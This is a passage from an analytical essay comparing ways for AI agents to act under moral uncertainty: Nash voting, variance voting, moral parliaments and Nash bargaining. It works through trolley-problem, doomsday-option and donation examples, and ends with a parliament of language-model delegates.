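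The same problem arises in the Colonel Blotto game, where two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs* (Avni, Ibsen-Jensen and Tkadlec, 2019) studies a game closer to Nash voting, in which two players bid from fixed budgets in successive rounds and both pay whatever they bid. It shows that a player who must win twice in a row needs a random strategy if its budget is between one and two times its opponent's. In Nash voting with two theories, this corresponds to the theory with the larger credence having a credence between one half and two thirds.

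For example, a theory with 65% credence can commit either 0.29 or 0.36 weighted votes to the first of two decisions, with equal probability. If it commits 0.29, a rival with 35% credence can win the first decision by spending more than 0.29 on it. If it commits 0.36, the rival can win the second decision by spending less than 0.06 on the first and saving the rest. The rival can't do both, so the larger theory wins both decisions at least half the time. Avni and colleagues' result implies that it can't guarantee more.

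A theory with a single rival needs more than two thirds of the credence to guarantee that it wins both of two votes, more than three quarters to guarantee all of three, and more than about 91% to guarantee all of ten. The majority's guaranteed control therefore weakens as the number of decisions in an episode grows.

Ecoffet and Lehman's networks were badly suited to random strategies of this kind, because the normal distribution behind their training votes clusters around one value and can't represent an even choice between two separate ones. The mean votes used for the charts can't represent it either. The mean of 0.29 and 0.36 is 0.325, which loses the first vote to any rival that commits 0.33. This doesn't prove that missing equilibria caused the instability, since networks that adapt to each other can also cycle when a stable equilibrium exists.

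Better training might help even when equilibrium play has to be random. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026), each goal has its own policy, and the policies bid for control of an agent. The highest bidder chooses the next few moves, and bids reduce a policy's reward instead of using up a budget. Shabadi and Mallik proved that when losing bids also reduce reward and at least three policies compete, no equilibrium in fixed bids exists if two policies clearly have more to gain than the rest and one of those two has more to gain than the other. They still trained the policies stably with small policy updates and large batches. Their policies also chose bids from a short list, which lets a network divide its probability between separate amounts. When bids did not reduce reward, every policy overbid, much as theories do in a one-vote episode.

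### Pareto efficiency and irrelevant alternatives

Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that Nash voting satisfies IIA but not Pareto efficiency. They base the first claim on one experiment, in which an irrelevant option changed the result of variance voting but not of Nash voting, and the second on the fact that Nash equilibria in general can be inefficient.

A simple example supports the claim about Pareto efficiency. Three theories each have one third of the credence, and all prefer A to B but spend their budgets on B. If one theory changed its vote to A, B would still win by two thirds to one third, so no theory gains by changing alone. Training would probably escape this equilibrium, because with only two options a vote for A never hurts a theory that prefers A.

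The part about IIA fails for some equilibria when there are three theories:

| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | A over B over C |
| 36% | B over C over A |
| 34% | C over A over B |

If the agent can choose only A or B and each theory votes for the one it prefers, A wins by 0.64 to 0.36. Adding C gives the theory with 30% credence a reason to vote for B instead of A, because it ranks C last. B then beats C by 0.66 to 0.34, and no theory can get a better result by changing only its own votes. Adding C has changed the agent's choice from A to B, even though C doesn't win. In another equilibrium of the same game A still wins, so whether Nash voting satisfies IIA here depends on which equilibrium the networks reach.

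### Limits of the experiments

In a single vote between two theories, stakes insensitivity and No Compromise follow from the voting rules, so they don't depend on how well the networks learned. The evidence is weaker for the more encouraging findings, that theories save votes for higher stakes and that uncertainty about opponents can restore compromise. Each comes from a single run in a small gridworld. Because both runs were unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman printed the chart they judged closest to the equilibrium instead of the final one. They also chose the training settings "somewhat arbitrarily" and did little tuning, so better settings might remove some of the instability.

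A single run can be misleading in this kind of training. Shabadi and Mallik ran each method ten times, and one variant of their auction scored about 38 on average, with a standard deviation of 50.

Later papers, such as Szabo and Modgil's, cite Ecoffet and Lehman for combining the values of different groups, but there seems to be no published replication of the Nash voting results. A replication would take little work or computing time, since the code is public and each original run took less than a day on a single processor.

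## Variance voting and moral parliaments compared with Nash voting

Under Nash voting, a theory casts whatever votes will win, so in a single vote between two theories the agent ignores stakes and never compromises. Variance voting computes each theory's votes from its preferences instead of letting the theory choose them. A moral parliament lets theories choose their votes, but also lets them make deals first.

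### Variance voting

MacAskill and colleagues defend variance voting for theories that have cardinal scores but no common scale, and Ecoffet and Lehman adapted it to agents that make many decisions in a row. Theory $i$'s preferences in state $s$ are the totals $Q_i(s,a)$ that it expects from each action under the shared policy. The agent rescales these totals into votes $V_i(s,a)$, which it then weights by credence and adds up as in Nash voting:

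$$V_i(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i$ over them. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ measures how widely the theory's scores spread around that average, and the expectation is over the states the agent visits. Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 also multiplies its $\sigma_i$ by 10, so its votes stay the same, as Proportional Say requires.

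In the double trolley problem with five people on the track, rescaling over that one decision gives these votes:

| | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, original scores | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Utilitarianism, rescaled | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Deontology, original scores | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, rescaled | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

Throwing the switch totals 0.39 at every credence. Pushing totals $2.35c - 1.37$ and doing nothing totals $0.98 - 2.35c$, where $c$ is the credence in utilitarianism. The agent therefore pushes when $c$ is above 75%, does nothing when $c$ is below 25%, and throws the switch in between. With ten people on the track, the range for the switch widens to about 23–88%. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agent also threw the switch when the credences were fairly similar, and did so more readily as $X$ grew.

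### Why divide by the standard deviation

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a simpler way to equalise theories, which is to give them all the same best and worst scores. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate a problem with this through the example of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden. If the two theories have the same range across all possible decisions, one lie is as bad under absolutism as 10 billion lives of agony under utilitarianism. Sophie must then tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even if a lie would save her family.

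Equalising the variance avoids this. A theory that places nearly every option at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so rescaling shrinks its scores more. MacAskill and colleagues also give a geometric argument. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that scores all options equally, since such a theory has no influence on the decision. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores.

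Ecoffet and Lehman reach the same rule from Nash voting. Suppose each theory's votes must be a rescaling of its true preferences:

$$V_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a)-\beta_i(s)}{\alpha_i}$$

The theory may choose only $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i(s)$, and each vote uses up its square from the theory's budget. Changing $\beta_i(s)$ moves the votes on all actions by the same amount, so it can't affect which action wins. The theory therefore picks the value that uses the least budget, which is the average $\mu_i(s)$. A smaller $\alpha_i$ makes the votes larger, so the theory picks the smallest one its budget allows.

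Let the episode have $n$ steps and every theory a budget of $nk$. (Any other common budget would multiply all the votes by the same factor.) Spending the whole budget means

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_i^2}\sum_s\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2 = nk$$

and solving for $\alpha_i$ gives the square root of the average variance, which is $\sigma_i$.

The proof assumes a fixed sequence of states. In a real episode, the votes influence which state the agent reaches next, so the proof shows that the two methods are similar but not that they are equivalent. The proof also uses the quadratic cost, while the main Nash voting results use the absolute-value cost.

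### Stakes and the doomsday test

If variance voting rescaled scores over a single decision, it would be insensitive to stakes in the classic trolley problem. Utilitarianism's two scores lie $(X-1)/2$ above and below their average. This distance equals their standard deviation, so utilitarianism's votes are 1 and −1 for any $X$. Deontology's votes are −1 and 1, so the theory with the higher credence wins, as under Nash voting.

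The sensitivity comes from averaging the variance over many situations. Suppose each episode has one vote and every $X$ from 1 to 10 is equally likely. Then $\sigma_i$ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology at every $X$, so utilitarianism's votes grow with the number of people on the track. Utilitarianism needs a credence of about 84% to win when $X$ is 2, but only about 37% when $X$ is 10.

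Variance voting is also Pareto efficient, because an action that every theory prefers always has a higher weighted sum. By Arrow's theorem, it must then violate IIA. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this by adding to the classic problem a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people and scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chooses this action, but adding it changes many of the agent's choices from switching to doing nothing.

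The one-vote version of the problem shows why:

| | $\sigma_i$ without doomsday | $\sigma_i$ with doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 2.6 | 140 |
| Deontology | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Adding the doomsday action divides deontology's votes on the other two actions by 9 and utilitarianism's by 54. In effect, most of each theory's influence now goes to opposing doomsday, and the share is larger for utilitarianism. With ten people on the track, the credence utilitarianism needs to win rises from about 37% to about 78%.

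Nash voting passed this test, and the boundary between switching and doing nothing stayed the same. Since no theory supports doomsday, none has to spend votes against it.

Deleting any option that every theory ranks below some other option is an incomplete fix. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favours doomsday, however small its credence, would bring the doomsday option back. They suggest computing the variance only over actions the agent actually takes, but they did not test this.

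### When the variances never settle

The variance depends on which states the agent visits, and those depend on the policy, which depends on the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman's learning algorithm, Variance-SARSA, therefore estimates the variance while it learns the policy. For each theory, one network learns $Q_i$ and another learns the average variance at each set of credences.

In their experiments the variances settled, but they also constructed a case in which the variances can't settle. Two theories have 50% credence each. The agent first goes left or right, and the theories favor opposite directions, each by 100 points. The agent then makes a minor choice on which the theories agree. If it went left, the options in that choice differ by 4 points for Theory 1 and 20 for Theory 2. If it went right, they differ by 20 points for Theory 1 and 4 for Theory 2.

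If the agent goes left, as Theory 2 wants, the average variances are 1,252 for Theory 1 and 1,300 for Theory 2. Theory 2's votes therefore shrink slightly more, so Theory 1 wins and the agent switches to going right. The variances then swap, and the agent switches back. The policy cycles forever, although going each way half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outline another algorithm that they expect would find this stable policy.

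### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In Newberry and Ord's version, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate, then each casts one vote on each motion. They negotiate believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the agent never acts on an option that almost no delegates support.

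The imagined lottery gives the majority's delegates a reason to bargain. In the double trolley problem with five people on the track and 55% credence in utilitarianism, the delegates expect a 55% chance of a push and a 45% chance of doing nothing if they make no deal. That lottery is worth −2.8 under utilitarianism and −2.2 under deontology, while the switch is worth −2 and −1, so both sides gain by agreeing on the switch. This holds for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%, the same range as under variance voting. A single Nash vote gives the majority no such incentive to compromise.

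The lottery would achieve little without enforceable deals. If the utilitarian delegates voted for the switch, the deontological delegates would still do better by voting to do nothing. Parliamentary delegates can bind each other to a compromise, propose new options or trade votes across motions, but the networks in Nash voting can't make binding promises.

Delegates have nothing to trade in the classic trolley problem, so the larger group wins at every value of $X$. Thus, although a parliament fixes the No Compromise problem, it can be just as insensitive to stakes in a single two-way decision.

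It is also hard to predict what a parliament would decide. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira has to order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30% in one that counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is a sensible judgement, but they did not calculate it, whereas Nash voting always produces a definite action.

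### Decisions taken separately

Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as a major defect of their proposal. With the cyclic rankings that illustrated Arrow's theorem, the parliament picks A over B, B over C and C over A when offered each pair alone. They think a method almost has to accept this defect to avoid fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence controls the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

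Another objection is that a parliament that decides one issue at a time can choose a combination of options that every theory considers worse than another available combination. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give an example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also donate \$1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has 50% credence in utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. Each cell lists utilitarianism's score first.

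| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The donation matters most under utilitarianism, and the killing matters most under common-sense morality. If a parliament voted on the two questions separately, both votes would tie. Breaking the ties by coin toss would give a one in four chance that Jenny kills somebody and gives the money to homeless people, which scores −9 under both theories. If the delegates settled both questions together, each theory's delegates would concede the question that matters less under their theory, and the outcome would score 9 under both.

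A parliament could avoid the problem by settling every choice of a lifetime at once, but Newberry and Ord accept that this would be intractable. Nash voting falls in between, because each theory's budget covers all the decisions in an episode. In Jenny's case, common-sense morality can spend its whole budget on preventing the killing while utilitarianism saves its budget for the donation. Both theories then score 9, and neither can do better by changing its own votes, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

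The equilibrium depends on the credences being equal. If common-sense morality has 60% credence and utilitarianism saves its whole budget for the donation vote, common-sense morality can win the first vote by spending very little and still outbid utilitarianism in the second. The budget makes the trade possible but does not enforce it. Theories also cannot trade across episodes, because their budgets refill.

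### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the parliamentary idea precise by leaving out the voting and modelling only the bargaining. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option that maximizes

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a)-d_i\big)^{C_i}$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the score of option $a$ under theory $i$, and $d_i$ is that theory's score if the theories fail to agree. The formula raises each theory's gain from an agreement to the power of the credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. Multiplying one theory's scores by 10 multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the choice doesn't depend on the scale.

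The bargaining solution, unlike a Nash equilibrium, describes a deal between parties who can commit to it. Suppose two theories score three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and each gets 0 if they reach no deal. The bargaining solution picks the middle option whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%, whereas a single Nash vote would pick the favourite of the theory with more credence. Variance voting picks the middle option over the same range, because both theories' scores have the same spread.

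Variance voting and the bargaining solution differ when there is a fixed sum to divide. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money spent on its cause, variance voting usually gives everything to one cause, while the bargaining solution divides the money in proportion to credence, provided that $d_i$ is the worst available outcome for each theory. This split looks attractive, but the bargaining solution rates it no higher than a weighted coin toss that gives the whole sum to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the two as equally good.

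They also object that the bargaining solution gives different answers in Jenny's case depending on whether she treats her choices as one decision or two. Choosing $d_i$ is also difficult, since there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. If $d_i$ is set to the worst available outcome, adding a doomsday option changes $d_i$, much as it changes the variance. They suggest ignoring any option that is worse than some other option under every theory, and note that variance-based methods can do the same. But this fix would also fail given a small credence in a theory that favours doomsday.

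Greaves and Cotton-Barratt initially concluded, tentatively, that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. They mainly compared it with versions that first equalise the theories' spread, as variance voting does. In the version published in 2024, they instead call it an open question which approach is better.

Many people seem to like the compromises that the formula favours. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three groups differently. In one scenario, one proposal saved each group \$51 per medical visit, while another saved two groups \$101 each and the third \$1. The second has the larger total, but the first has the larger product. When the total and the product favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product.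 The groups were made up of people, and their gains were measured in shared units such as dollars, so the finding is only weak evidence about theories that have no common scale.

### Dividing resources instead of votes

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to its credence. Theories may make deals with each other. If they make no deal, each spends its own share as it likes, and this outcome is the disagreement point. For example, if the agent has 60% credence in one theory, 60% of a donation goes to that theory's favourite cause by default.

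Bargaining matters when the theories' preferred actions would counteract each other. In one example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours funding contraception. If half the money went to each cause, the effects would cancel out. Both theories assign some value to malaria nets, so the bargaining solution gives all the money to those.

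When the agent can't divide a choice, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a chance of deciding equal to its credence, and let the theories bargain before the draw. If the theories reach no agreement, the agent either follows the draw or takes the option most likely to win it. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether following a random draw is acceptable. Taking the most likely option avoids randomness, but in the classic trolley problem the agent then follows the theory with the higher credence, whatever the stakes.

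They also reply to the objection about Jenny's two choices, arguing that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now and that a person in Jenny's position can easily decide both questions together. It is less clear how this applies to a reinforcement learning agent, which selects one small move at a time but learns its whole policy in training.

### Parliaments of AI delegates

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose building a parliament from language models. Each delegate represents a moral theory and has three parts. A generator writes an answer to a moral question, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest, and an evaluator scores the results from 0 to 1. The system weights the scores by credence and picks the answer with the highest total. This last step is MEC on a scale the designers have fixed, so any compromise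 must come from the editing.

The experiment tested only the evaluators and involved no bargaining. Claude, Bard and ChatGPT received 40 examples that people had scored under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and then scored 20 new answers. Their error was 57.3% lower than that of models that gave a single overall score without any examples. The examples alone might explain much of that improvement.
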